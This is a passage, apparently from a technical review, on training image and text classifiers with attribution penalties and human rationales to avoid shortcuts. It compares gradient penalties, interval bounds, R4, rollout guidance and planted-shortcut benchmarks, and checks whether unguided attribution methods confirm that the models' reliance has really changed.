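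The main synthetic test was a harder version of Decoy MNIST. The decoy fills half of each image and can appear on either side of the digit. At test time, it matches a random other digit. The lowest accuracy on any digit was 10.5% with ordinary training, 46.2% with the gradient penalty and 47.6% with interval bounds. The median size of the gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with interval bounds. The two methods therefore had almost the same accuracy, even though the quantity that the 2017 penalty minimises differed nearly 3,000-fold between them.

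Scale is part of the explanation, because dividing all of a network's class scores by 100 divides all of their gradients by 100 without changing any classification. A small masked gradient is therefore more informative when compared with the gradient on the relevant region. The ratio of masked to relevant gradient was 0.26 for the gradient penalty and 0.05 for interval bounds. By this measure, the interval-bounds network depended relatively less on the decoy, even though its masked gradient was much larger.

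Combining the two methods raised worst-digit accuracy to 95.0%. The paper attributes the gain to their complementary weaknesses. The gradient penalty flattened the model's response to the digit as well as to the decoy, while interval bounds left the model partly dependent on the decoy because so many pixels carried it.

A calculation in the paper shows that training with random noise becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training a linear model with independent noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features gives them a combined weight of D/(D + K). For K = 10, this is 9% with one irrelevant feature, 50% with ten and 91% with a hundred. Independent noise averages out over many pixels, so the model can still recover the shortcut from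 their mean.

On real images the gains were smaller. In the ISIC collection of skin lesions, about half of the benign pictures contain a coloured patch, and none of the cancerous ones do. Worst-group accuracy was 55.9% with ordinary training, 60.2% with the gradient penalty, 64.4% with the search, and 67.5% with the search and the gradient penalty together. The paper also reports a test that replaced the patches with an average colour that resembled skin. Accuracy on those benign images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the model trained with the search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. The standard deviations after removal were about 17 points over three runs, so the ranking of the two is uncertain. The filled area may account for some of the drop, but the results suggest that models trained to ignore the patch still used it.

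A method that detects saturation doesn't necessarily make a good penalty. On the half-image decoys, models trained with a penalty on integrated gradients had an average accuracy of 26.7%, compared with 72.5% for those trained with a penalty on plain gradients. In a small vision transformer, worst-digit accuracy was 8.1% with or without a penalty on attention maps, while the search raised it to 37.4%.

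On ISIC, training with the search took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.2 times for interval bounds and 2.3 times for the gradient penalty. However, the interval bounds widen from layer to layer, and the paper recommends them only for small networks.

### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient as the object of the penalty but measure it away from the training image too. Their argument starts from a second-order expansion. If d is a change confined to the masked region, and H is the matrix of second derivatives at x, then

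f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · d + ½ dᵀHd

The 2017 penalty shrinks ∇f(x) on the masked features but does not constrain the Hessian H. If the gradient changes quickly as those features change, a gradient near zero at x is little help in predicting the output at x + d.

In the tanh example, however, adding the second-order term still does not give the true change. Flipping s from +1 to −1 at k = 1 gives −0.84 from the slope and −1.28 from the curvature, a total of −2.12 against a true change of −1.52. At k = 5 the two terms are −0.002 and −0.018, while the true change is −2.00. A saturated unit has almost no slope or curvature at the training points, so penalising H at those points would also miss it.

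The proposed remedy doesn't have this weakness. *Robustly right for the right reasons*, or R4, penalises the largest masked gradient anywhere in a ball of radius ε around the training input, moving only the masked features:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, where ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε

If this maximum is δ, changing the masked features within the ball can move the output by at most δε, because the output can't change by more than the steepest slope times the distance. Ghitu and colleagues derive the looser bound δε(1 + ε/2). One step of their proof assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivatives, which is false in general. For example, the function sin(1000x)/1000 has a slope of at most 1 but a second derivative of up to 1,000. Their conclusion still holds, because the simpler argument doesn't need that step.

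As with κ, the protection reaches only as far as the ball. For the tanh unit, the largest squared gradient within a given distance of s = 1 is:

| Radius | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 |

At a radius of 0.5, the penalty is still lower for the unit that relies more on the shortcut. The order reverses once the ball is wide enough to include the steep part at 0.

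The maximum is again too hard to compute exactly, and Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways:

- Rand-R4 draws random changes to the masked features and keeps the largest value it finds.
- Adv-R4 climbs towards a large value by gradient steps, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it.
- Cert-R4 applies interval bounds to both the forward pass and the backward pass that computes the gradient, which yields a guaranteed upper limit.

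Random sampling and search can miss the steepest point and so underestimate the maximum, while the certified version overestimates it. As the paper writes them, all three procedures measure how much the gradient changes from its value at x, not how large it is. These are nearly equal when the gradient at x is close to zero, as in a saturated unit. But in a linear model that uses the shortcut, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a penalty on its change alone would be zero.

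Ghitu and colleagues tested six datasets. Decoy MNIST has small grey patches in the corners, so its figures cannot be compared with those for the half-image decoys. Decoy DERM adds coloured corner patches to skin images. Decoy IMDB puts "spielberg" before every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" before every negative one, then inserts one of the two at random in each test review. For text, the random and adversarial versions replace marked words with others from a list of known shortcuts.

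The other three datasets are ISIC, a set of photographs of healthy and diseased plant leaves in which the background indicates the label, and a subset of Salient ImageNet, where people have marked relevant and irrelevant regions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, except in the last row, which gives relative core sensitivity. This score has a maximum of 100 and is higher when noise in the relevant region reduces accuracy more than noise in the irrelevant region does.

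| Dataset | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Interval bounds on output + gradient penalty | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Decoy IMDB | 0.1 | 64.7 | – | 74.0 | 83.0 | – |
| ISIC | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plant leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
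| Salient ImageNet | 48.5 | 51.6 | – | 62.4 | 68.5 | – |

All three versions of R4 beat the plain gradient penalty on every dataset where they were available. Some of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. On the plant leaves, for example, the standard deviation was 21 points for the gradient penalty and 29 for Rand-R4, but only 1 for Cert-R4. Weight decay also accounts for some of the older methods' performance, according to Ghitu and colleagues' ablation.

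The ISIC results show most clearly that a small gradient does not mean a better model. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how widely the masked gradient could vary when the masked features changed. The average was 0.0017 for the gradient penalty, 0.42 for ordinary training and 1.39 for Rand-R4, which had the best worst-group accuracy. Selecting the model with the most stable masked gradient would have meant choosing a worst-group accuracy of 63.0% over one of 78.2%. Under the gradient penalty, the gradient on the relevant features was equally stable, at 0.002, and average accuracy dropped from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that this model had become insensitive to the whole image and had learned poorly from all of it.

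They also argue that bounding the gradient is better than bounding the output when there are many irrelevant features. For a linear model with k such features, they show that limiting the change in output to τ allows the weights on those features to reach a norm of √k · τ/ε. That calculation assumes that only one feature changes at a time. If training does limit the worst joint change, √k disappears from the bound, because the change in output then reflects the combined weight of all the features. The case for R4 over the earlier proposal therefore rests more on the experiments than on this argument.

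Cert-R4 inherits the limits of interval bounds. Ghitu and colleagues did not report Cert-R4 results for the two larger pretrained networks, which they used for Salient ImageNet and the film reviews. On the decoy datasets, Cert-R4's accuracy dropped quickly when they added or removed layers without retuning.

### Features that act in combination

Two inputs can also matter jointly when neither matters alone. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has a gradient of (0, 0) at the point (0, 0), and changing either input by itself leaves the output at 0. Changing both to 1 raises the output to 1. The second-order expansion captures this effect exactly, through the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂. A penalty on the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, even though the output depends on the two inputs together.

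*Interpretations are useful* uses contextual decomposition, an attribution method that scores a chosen group of inputs. At each layer, it splits the activations into β, the part that comes from the group, and γ, the rest, and passes both forward. At the output, β + γ equals the class score, and β is the group's attribution. A developer can penalise β's distance from a target, usually zero, during training. Computing β takes only a forward pass, so training needs no second derivative.

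The paper tested this penalty on coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the test images inverted the colours. An ordinary network classified the digits by colour, so it scored 0.2% on the test images, where guessing would score 10%. The gradient penalty also gave 0.2%. A penalty on expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, gave 10.0%, but only because the network predicted the same class for every image. The contextual decomposition penalty gave 31.0%.

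The successful penalty pushed the contribution of individual pixels towards zero, without a mask around the colour, on the reasoning that one pixel can reveal a colour but a shape requires several. It therefore relied on knowing how the shortcut differs from the intended feature. Even so, 31% is far below what a standard network achieves on ordinary digits, so much of the dependence on colour must have remained.

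Contextual decomposition has no clear advantage over the gradient penalty for shortcuts with a definite location. *Interpretations are useful* reports 97.2% accuracy with contextual decomposition on corner decoys and 99.0% with the gradient penalty. Friedrich and colleagues found 97.1% and 98.8% on the same task, and 76.7% and 89.4% on the version with pictures of clothing.

The evidence from skin images is mixed. In *Interpretations are useful*, AUROC on images without patches was 0.87 with ordinary training, 0.89 with contextual decomposition and 0.75 with the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty may have been at a disadvantage, because memory limits forced small batches and little tuning. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, which trained a small network from scratch, the two penalties had almost the same worst-group accuracy on ISIC, 60.9% and 60.2%.

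### Shortcuts that no mask can separate

The coloured digits also pose a problem that a better attribution method cannot solve, because a mask marks only locations, and the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels. Marking those pixels as irrelevant penalises the model for using the shape as well as the colour, while leaving them unmarked lets it use either.

The same holds for a tint over a whole photograph. Suppose every pixel is xⱼ = oⱼ + c, where oⱼ is the scene and c is a tint that predicts the label. The model's sensitivity to the tint is

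∂f/∂c = Σⱼ ∂f/∂xⱼ

A mask over the background can bring the background terms to zero, but it does not constrain the sum over the object's pixels. The model can then use the tint in the object's pixels while its attribution map lies entirely inside the correct region. R4 and training on perturbations do not prevent this, because they change only the masked pixels.

Masking every pixel helps less than one might expect, because a squared penalty is very small when the model's dependence is spread over many pixels. Take a linear model whose score changes by 1 when the shortcut's brightness changes by 0.1. If the shortcut occupies 16 pixels and the model weights them equally, each gradient is 0.625 and the squares add up to 6.25. If it covers all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, the squares add up to only 0.002. The model relies on the shortcut equally in both cases and nothing has saturated,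 but the penalty is more than 3,000 times smaller in the second.

Either a condition on the sum of the gradients or training on images with altered tints would remove the dependence on the tint. Both require the developer to know that the tint is the shortcut, and neither uses a mask.

Images can also contain several shortcuts at once, only some of which can be masked. In ISIC, the masks cover the coloured patches, but *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* notes that the benign images with patches are also consistently at a smaller scale. No set of pixels represents scale, so a model could ignore every patch and still recognise these images by the apparent size of the lesion.

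Drawing larger masks to be safe can reduce accuracy. When Ghitu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the masks, enlarging them reduced R4's worst-group accuracy the most, because the penalty then suppressed relevant features too. Shrinking the masks had little effect.

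## Whether other attribution methods confirm the improvement

A developer who has trained a model with an attribution penalty can check the result by recomputing the maps with an *unguided* attribution, which is any method other than the *guided* one used in the training loss. If the model now relies more on the marked parts of the input, any faithful method should show the change. If only the guided map improves, the penalty probably changed the map without much changing what the model relies on.

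Ferreira, Titov and Aziz made this comparison for text classifiers in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024, revised February 2025). In text, the mask is usually a *rationale*, the words a person marks as the reason for the label.

### How the comparison worked

The classifiers learned to tell positive from negative film reviews using SST-2, which has 6,920 training sentences of about 25 tokens (words or parts of words) each. People had rated the sentiment of phrases in these sentences, and a heuristic turned the ratings into rationales. The model was BigBird-RoBERTa, a pretrained 12-layer transformer that can process long texts. It adds a summary token to the start of each text and predicts the label from that token's final vector.

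The training loss was the classification loss plus λ times an explanation loss. The explanation loss was the mean absolute difference between the attribution map and the rationale, so it covered the whole map, unlike the 2017 penalty. Three attribution methods needed little enough compute to be used as guides: top-layer attention (the summary token's attention weights in the last layer), attention rollout and gradient times input. Top-layer attention covers only one layer, while the other two depend on the whole network.

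Ferreira and colleagues used two other methods, ALTI and DecompX, only for measurement. ALTI combines the layers much as rollout does, but also accounts for the vectors that attention moves between positions. DecompX splits each position's vector into contributions from the input tokens and follows them through every component of the network, including the feed-forward layers that rollout and ALTI leave out. One version also follows them through the classification head to the output. On a classifier trained without rationales, ALTI and DecompX were the most faithful of the methods, judging by how predictions changed when only the highest-ranked tokens were kept or when those tokens were removed.

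The plausibility score was the AUROC for separating marked from unmarked tokens, multiplied by 100, so a random map scores 50. Each figure below is an average over 15 random seeds, and bold type marks the guided method.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Joint, attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
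| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 58.0 |
| Constrained, attention | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Constrained, gradient × input | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 61.3 |

### Joint training

Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. When top-layer attention guided the training, plausibility measured with that same method rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Plausibility rose from 59.0 to 64.5 with ALTI and did not change with rollout, gradient times input or DecompX.

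Ferreira and colleagues also compared maps without using the rationales. They computed maps for the same sentence in an ordinary classifier and a guided one, then calculated the rank correlation between the two maps. For reference, they compared two ordinary classifiers with different seeds. For top-layer attention, the correlation was 0.57 between ordinary classifiers and −0.06 between an ordinary and an attention-guided one. For DecompX without the head, it was 0.64 in both cases, so by this measure the guided classifier resembled an ordinary one as closely as two ordinary ones resembled each other.

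Guidance through rollout or top-layer attention hardly changed even the guided maps. With rollout, they went from 27.9 to 28.7. When Ferreira and colleagues trained models on the explanation loss alone, that loss fell to 0.032 for rollout, but in joint training it fell only to 0.064. For top-layer attention, the values were 0.030 and 0.040. Raising λ as far as 100 brought both explanation losses close to their minimum, but the classification loss rose as they fell, and faster with rollout. Ferreira and colleagues chose λ by classification loss, so the joint models with rollout largely ignored the rationales.

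### How one layer can satisfy the check

Attention weights refer to positions, and by the last layer a position no longer holds only its own word. Each layer mixes information between positions. Suppose that a director's name predicts the label in the training reviews, and that a review also contains the marked word "wonderful". In a lower layer, the position of "wonderful" takes 80% of its content from the name and 20% from itself. In the last layer, the summary token puts all its attention on the position of "wonderful". Top-layer attention then gives "wonderful" 1 and the name 0, a perfect match with the rationale. Rollout multiplies the weights along the way and gives "wonderful" 0.2 and the name 0.8. (The example leaves out the skip connections, which carry each position's vector past a layer unchanged and which rollout includes.)

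Those connections provide a second route, because the summary token can take in information about the name in a lower layer and carry it past the last layer's attention to the classification head. In either case, the explanation loss can reach its target while the prediction still depends on the name.

The results for individual layers fit this account. Under joint training with top-layer attention, the plausibility of attention rose from 36 to 79 in the last layer and from 37 to 45 in the layer before it. In the first ten layers, it changed by at most one point. The plausibility of DecompX, calculated up to each layer in turn, changed by no more than about two points at any layer.

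Rollout is harder to satisfy in this way because its value at layer l depends on its value at the layer below. Write aₗ for the rollout weights at layer l, hₗ for the vectors there, and aₗ = ρ(hₗ, hₗ₋₁; aₗ₋₁). The gradient that training uses is then

∂aₗ/∂θ = (∂ρ/∂hₗ)(∂hₗ/∂θ) + (∂ρ/∂hₗ₋₁)(∂hₗ₋₁/∂θ) + (∂ρ/∂aₗ₋₁)(∂aₗ₋₁/∂θ)

The last term is missing for top-layer attention. Lower layers still receive some gradient through their vectors, but nothing rewards them for attending to the marked words themselves. With rollout, the last term repeats at every layer down to the input. Rollout still ignores the size of the vectors that attention moves, so a model could in principle attend strongly to a marked word whose vector contributes almost nothing.

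### Forcing the explanation loss down

To see what happens when a model actually meets the explanation target, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the sum of the two losses with a constrained problem, minimising the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss at or below b. They set b close to the lowest explanation loss reached by training on that loss alone. In effect, the weight on the explanation loss keeps rising as long as that loss is above b.

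The constraint made little difference when top-layer attention was the guide. Guided plausibility rose further, to 87.6, but DecompX's score fell from 58.5 to 57.6. When rollout was the guide, every method's score changed. DecompX reached 76.9, ALTI 87.9 and gradient times input 67.6, and attention became more plausible in all 12 layers. The change partly carried over to Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. On 50 of these reviews, for which Ferreira and colleagues had prepared rationales, DecompX's score rose from 59.5 to 65.5.

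The next table gives classification performance as macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, in per cent. The model was trained on SST-2. The other four collections are new to it and contain much longer reviews, averaging 786 tokens in Movies.

| Training | SST-2 test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
| Joint, attention | 94.33 | 93.10 | 95.09 | 91.87 | 84.10 |
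| Joint, rollout | 94.09 | 92.72 | 94.77 | 91.88 | 84.15 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 94.13 | 91.11 | 94.72 | 91.30 | 84.29 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.45 | 90.59 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.38 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 |
| Constrained, gradient × input | 91.59 | 75.80 | 88.99 | 83.35 | 79.95 |

The models whose unguided maps improved most classified worse on SST-2 and on the new datasets. With constrained rollout, scores fell by 3.3 points on SST-2 and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the others. This drop clearly exceeded the variation between seeds on every dataset except Movies. Constrained training with gradient times input was unstable. Only about one run in three reduced both training losses, so Ferreira and colleagues trained additional models to obtain 15 usable ones.

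Joint training scored slightly higher than training without rationales on the new collections, but the gains did not correspond to how plausible the maps were. Rollout guidance raised the Movies score by 1.7 points and attention guidance by 2.1, although rollout guidance had left all the maps almost unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the average gain to fewer runs that generalise badly. On Movies, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.4 points without rationales to 2.4 with attention guidance.

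They conclude that greater reliance on marked words does not explain the improvement on new data. The evidence for this is good, at least for sentiment in this one model, but it is weaker for the further idea that relying on marked words harms generalisation. The rollout target requires each marked token to receive an equal share and every other token to receive none. An unmarked "but" or "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, and a model that meets this target has little room to use it. The lower scores may therefore come from how strict the target is rather than from reliance on marked words.

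### Why the scores did not pick the best model

Runs that differ only in their random seed can perform very differently on new data, so a developer would like a score that predicts which will do well. Ferreira and colleagues plotted each model's F1 on the new collections against its plausibility on SST-2, using several attribution methods and three ways of scoring plausibility, and found no correlation.

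Choosing a training procedure by these averages would miss one that scores higher on Movies. A developer who chose by the plausibility of top-layer attention would take constrained attention, which has a plausibility score of 87.6 and scores 90.59 on Movies. A developer who distrusted the guided method and chose by ALTI or DecompX would take constrained rollout, which scores 89.56 on Movies. Joint attention training scores 93.10.

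Plausibility scores vary too little within a single training procedure to distinguish the runs. Among the classifiers trained without rationales, the DecompX score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 4.4 points for F1 on Movies. A score on short sentences may also not reflect problems in reviews thirty times as long.

Measuring plausibility on the new reviews did not help either. On Movies, however, Ferreira and colleagues had to use gradient times input, because ALTI and DecompX needed too much time or memory for such long texts. Gradient-times-input maps of the same review had a rank correlation of only 0.32 even between two ordinary classifiers, so this part of the result could reflect a noisy measure as much as a missing relationship.

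### Studies that report gains from rationales

The main earlier evidence for large gains comes from *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which used the same model and training data. It reported that attention guidance raised accuracy on Movies from 89.8% to 96.2% and on Yelp from 92.1% to 94.8%, with no significant change on SST-2. These are averages over three seeds, and the standard deviation on Movies without rationales was 6.8 points. With 15 seeds, Ferreira and colleagues found a gain on Movies about a third as large. Joshi and colleagues also replaced individual rationales with a general list of sentiment words. Under gradient-times-input guidance, accuracy on Movies was 95.8% with the list and 95.5% with individual rationales, so the gain did not require rationales for particular reviews.

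Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, provide stronger evidence that rationales can help. Their task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Models often take the shortcut of guessing from the second sentence alone. Stacey and colleagues trained three attention heads in BERT's last layer to match human explanations and averaged the results over 25 seeds. Accuracy rose from 89.77% to 90.17% on the standard test, and from 79.36% to 80.15% on examples that a model using only the second sentence gets wrong. It also rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points on three other test sets and fell by 0.4 points on a fourth, though the fall was not significant.

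A control with shuffled explanations scored 89.50% on the standard test, worse than with no explanations, so the gain depended on which words people chose. In the layer below the guided heads, the share of attention on the first sentence rose from 31% to 55%, whereas Ferreira and colleagues found little change below the top layer. Stacey and colleagues measured this shift with attention, which belongs to the same family as the guide, but the accuracy gain on examples that defeat the shortcut does not depend on any attribution method. Guidance in one layer can evidently alter behaviour, even if only slightly.

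Results from 2025 are mixed. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, guided last-layer attention in four models on 14 versions of text classification tasks. Average performance improved in six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. Confidence intervals, each based on three runs, show a consistent improvement in about 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task. The clearest improvement was in BERT's recognition of arguments on unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by a relative 14%. Kamp and colleagues did not recompute attributions with unguided methods, so their results don't explain why performance improved.

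Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) classified cancer pathology reports in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*. In preliminary tests, using rationales to guide attention worked less well than adding them to the training data as short texts. Adding 96,679 rationales this way raised a standard model's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of full reports raised it to 90.3%.

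### Guided and unguided maps in hate-speech detection

*HateXplain* (2020) made an earlier comparison of guided and unguided maps, using about 20,000 social media posts with rationales. It compared a recurrent network whose attention layer was trained to match the rationales with one trained without them. The guided network's attention maps had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a map ranks the marked words (0.841, up from 0.643). For LIME maps of the same two networks, which the training did not guide, the area rose from 0.650 to 0.685, less than a fifth of the gain for attention.

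With BERT, the same training lowered plausibility from 0.778 to 0.626 for attention and from 0.747 to 0.722 for LIME, yet macro F1 rose from 0.674 to 0.687. Rollout guidance in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments likewise improved classification without improving the maps. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) used LIME to compare this BERT model with one that learned from rationales without guiding attention. The second model had more plausible maps but lower accuracy.

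A more recent method shows why the guided score alone can mislead. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, guided a single attention head of BERT and then presented that head's weights as the explanation. Compared with ordinary BERT, the score for overlap with the rationales was 0.539 rather than 0.130, and macro F1 was 0.682 rather than 0.674. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the new explanations as more faithful. But removing the highlighted words lowered the predicted probability by 0.417, less than the 0.447 for the words that ordinary BERT's attention highlighted. A second test, which keeps only the highlighted words, favoured the new method.

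They also report that guiding any head in the upper half of the network gave similar results, which they interpret as robustness. The results would also be similar if any one head could learn to reproduce the rationales while the other heads continued to make the prediction. One of their examples fits this reading: the guided head put 99% of its attention on a reclaimed slur in a friendly post, and the model correctly classified the post as inoffensive. The evidence that the post was inoffensive must have come from the words that the head ignored or from information that other parts of the network had already combined with the slur.

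### Choosing an unguided method

A second attribution method helps only if it can detect what the first one misses. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that attribution methods share a few techniques: perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. Two methods with different names can therefore be nearly the same calculation. For instance, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) notes that gradient times input is a special case of integrated gradients that uses only one gradient from the path. The two formulas coincide when the baseline is black and that gradient is taken at the input itself. A tester who penalised one during training and measured with a coarse version of the other would learn very little about whether the model had improved.

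Ferreira and colleagues' results for ALTI illustrate the risk. ALTI builds on attention weights, and under attention guidance its score rose by 5.5 points in joint training and 9.3 in constrained training, while DecompX's did not rise. Almost all of the gain in joint training came from the last two layers, where the guidance acted. A tester who used only ALTI would have reported that an independent method confirmed the improvement. After attention guidance, the unguided method should therefore account for the network's other components too, as DecompX does, or change the words and rerun the model, as occlusion does. Chen and colleagues' image models mostly passed a test with unguided maps, though transfer between methods raises separate questions for images.

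An improvement in unguided maps is necessary evidence that reliance has shifted, provided the methods that produce them are sensitive enough to detect the shift, but it is not sufficient. Ferreira and colleagues trained some models on the rollout explanation loss alone. That loss depends only on attention weights, so it never trained the classification head, and the models did not learn to classify reviews. Yet every unguided map agreed with the rationales far better than the ordinary classifier's did, scoring 88.2 on ALTI, 77.1 on DecompX with the head and 72.9 on gradient times input.

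## Whether more attribution on the object means less use of the shortcut

The film reviews in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments contained no planted shortcut, so nobody could directly measure how much the classifiers relied on one. With composite images, researchers can plant a shortcut, randomise it and count the errors. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, which compares two ways of using the same masks. Constraining the attribution map raised attribution mass by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with a randomised shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Using the masks to change the training images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

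### Three planted shortcuts

The benchmark pastes items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures, onto photographs from another standard collection, CIFAR-10. The network has to name the item, which belongs to one of ten classes and varies in size, angle and position. The mask is the outline of the item. There are three versions with a shortcut:

- In the patch version, a coloured square in the upper-left corner indicates the class, much as pen marks or border artefacts can in pictures of skin.
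- In the background version, the kind of photograph behind the item indicates the class.
- In the colour version, a tint over the whole image does so, as a difference between scanners might.

During training, the shortcut matches the class with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, depending on the version. A fourth version has no shortcut. One test set keeps the training correlation, and the other assigns the shortcut at random, so it matches the class one time in ten. In the 0.95 version, a network that used only the shortcut would score about 95% on the first test set and 10% on the second.

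Dembinsky and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. Without guidance, stronger correlations raised accuracy on the first test set and lowered it on the second, so the networks had learned the shortcuts. Both effects were largest with patches and tints. The results below are for ResNet18. The transformer started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve, but the conclusions about accuracy, reliance and attribution mass were the same.

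### Changing the images or constraining the map

The study takes its four training objectives from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which combined them for models that answer questions about pictures. Each objective adds a term, weighted by λ, to the classification loss.

| Objective | Added loss | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Cross-entropy on the object alone, with the correct label | Training images |
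| Uncertainty | KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the output when the object is missing | Training images |
| Invariance | Attribution outside the mask | Attribution map |
| Alignment | 1 − cosine similarity between map and mask | Attribution map |

For Sufficiency, the network also trains on a copy of each image in which the average colour replaces everything except the clothing. For Uncertainty, a circle hides the clothing, including its outline, and the loss grows as the network becomes more confident. This loss uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the network's prediction is from an even split across the ten classes. It is 0 if each class gets 10%, and 1.85 if one class gets 91% and the others 1% each. Neither objective involves an attribution method or a second derivative.

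Invariance and Alignment use the absolute input gradient for the correct class, normalised over the image. If the map sums to 1, Invariance is one minus attribution mass, which makes it equivalent to Rao and colleagues' Energy loss. Normalising prevents the network from lowering the loss by shrinking all its gradients together. But attribution mass can still rise without a change in how the network responds to the shortcut. If the gradients add up to 1 on the clothing and 1 on the patch, attribution mass is 0.5. If the total on the clothing then grows to 3 and the total on the patch stays at 1, attribution mass rises to 0.75.

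### Measuring the network and the map separately

The first measurement is accuracy on the test set with the shortcut randomised. The second is accuracy on object-only images minus accuracy on shortcut-only images, which shows how much more the network relies on the object than on the shortcut. Object-only images show the clothing on a plain background, while shortcut-only images show just the patch, the photograph or the tint, which now always matches the class. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut could reach 100% on shortcut-only images, and one that does not use it would score about 10%.

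The third measurement is attribution mass under six methods: the input gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Of the six, training used only the input gradient.

The fourth is faithfulness. It uses the decaying degradation score, described by its inventors in Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*. The tester replaces the pixels of an image in steps of 5%, once starting with the highest attributions and once with the lowest. After step i, Mᵢ is 1 if the network still predicts its original class in the first sequence, and 0 otherwise; Lᵢ is the same for the second sequence. With n steps, the score is

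Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the prediction should change early in the first sequence and late in the second. The cubed factor gives more weight to early steps, where the map's highest and lowest attributions are at stake. With 20 steps, the first five carry 67% of the weight. (LIME and SHAP score larger regions, so for them each step replaces a region.)

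For every objective and version of the benchmark, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ with five random seeds each. They kept the value that gave the highest accuracy with the shortcut randomised, and applied the other three measurements to the networks trained with that value.

### Where behaviour changed

The sufficiency objective improved accuracy most clearly, on patches and on strongly correlated backgrounds. Showing only the clothing removes both shortcuts from the copy and keeps the evidence for the correct answer. Where the correlation was weak or absent, no objective helped much, because the network relied little on a shortcut. As expected, many of the gains came with lower accuracy on the test set that kept the correlation.

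Tints were harder to deal with because cutting out the clothing cannot cleanly remove a tint that covers the whole image. Sufficiency's gains were smaller and less regular on tints. Invariance and Alignment came closer to matching Sufficiency there, although their own improvements remained small and inconsistent. Uncertainty rarely helped on any version. Combining all four objectives improved some of the patch results, but the gains were not additive, and the combination often considerably reduced accuracy on the test set with the original correlation.

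The results on object-only and shortcut-only images were similar to those above. Without guidance, the network scored higher on the patch alone than on the clothing alone at every correlation, but it came to rely on backgrounds and tints only as the correlation grew. Sufficiency shifted the network towards the clothing most consistently, again for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on shortcut-only images, but it often lowered accuracy on object-only images too.

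However, this second measurement isn't independent of the training. Sufficiency trains the network on clothing against a plain background, as in the object-only images, so some of the increase may come from training on such images. Uncertainty has a similar problem with shortcut-only images, because a network could learn to give an undecided answer whenever no clothing is visible and still follow the patch when clothing is present. Combining all four objectives often greatly reduced accuracy on shortcut-only patches and backgrounds, but didn't always give the best accuracy on complete images. The test with a randomised shortcut is more trustworthy in this respect, because its images look like ordinary training images and only the correlation differs.

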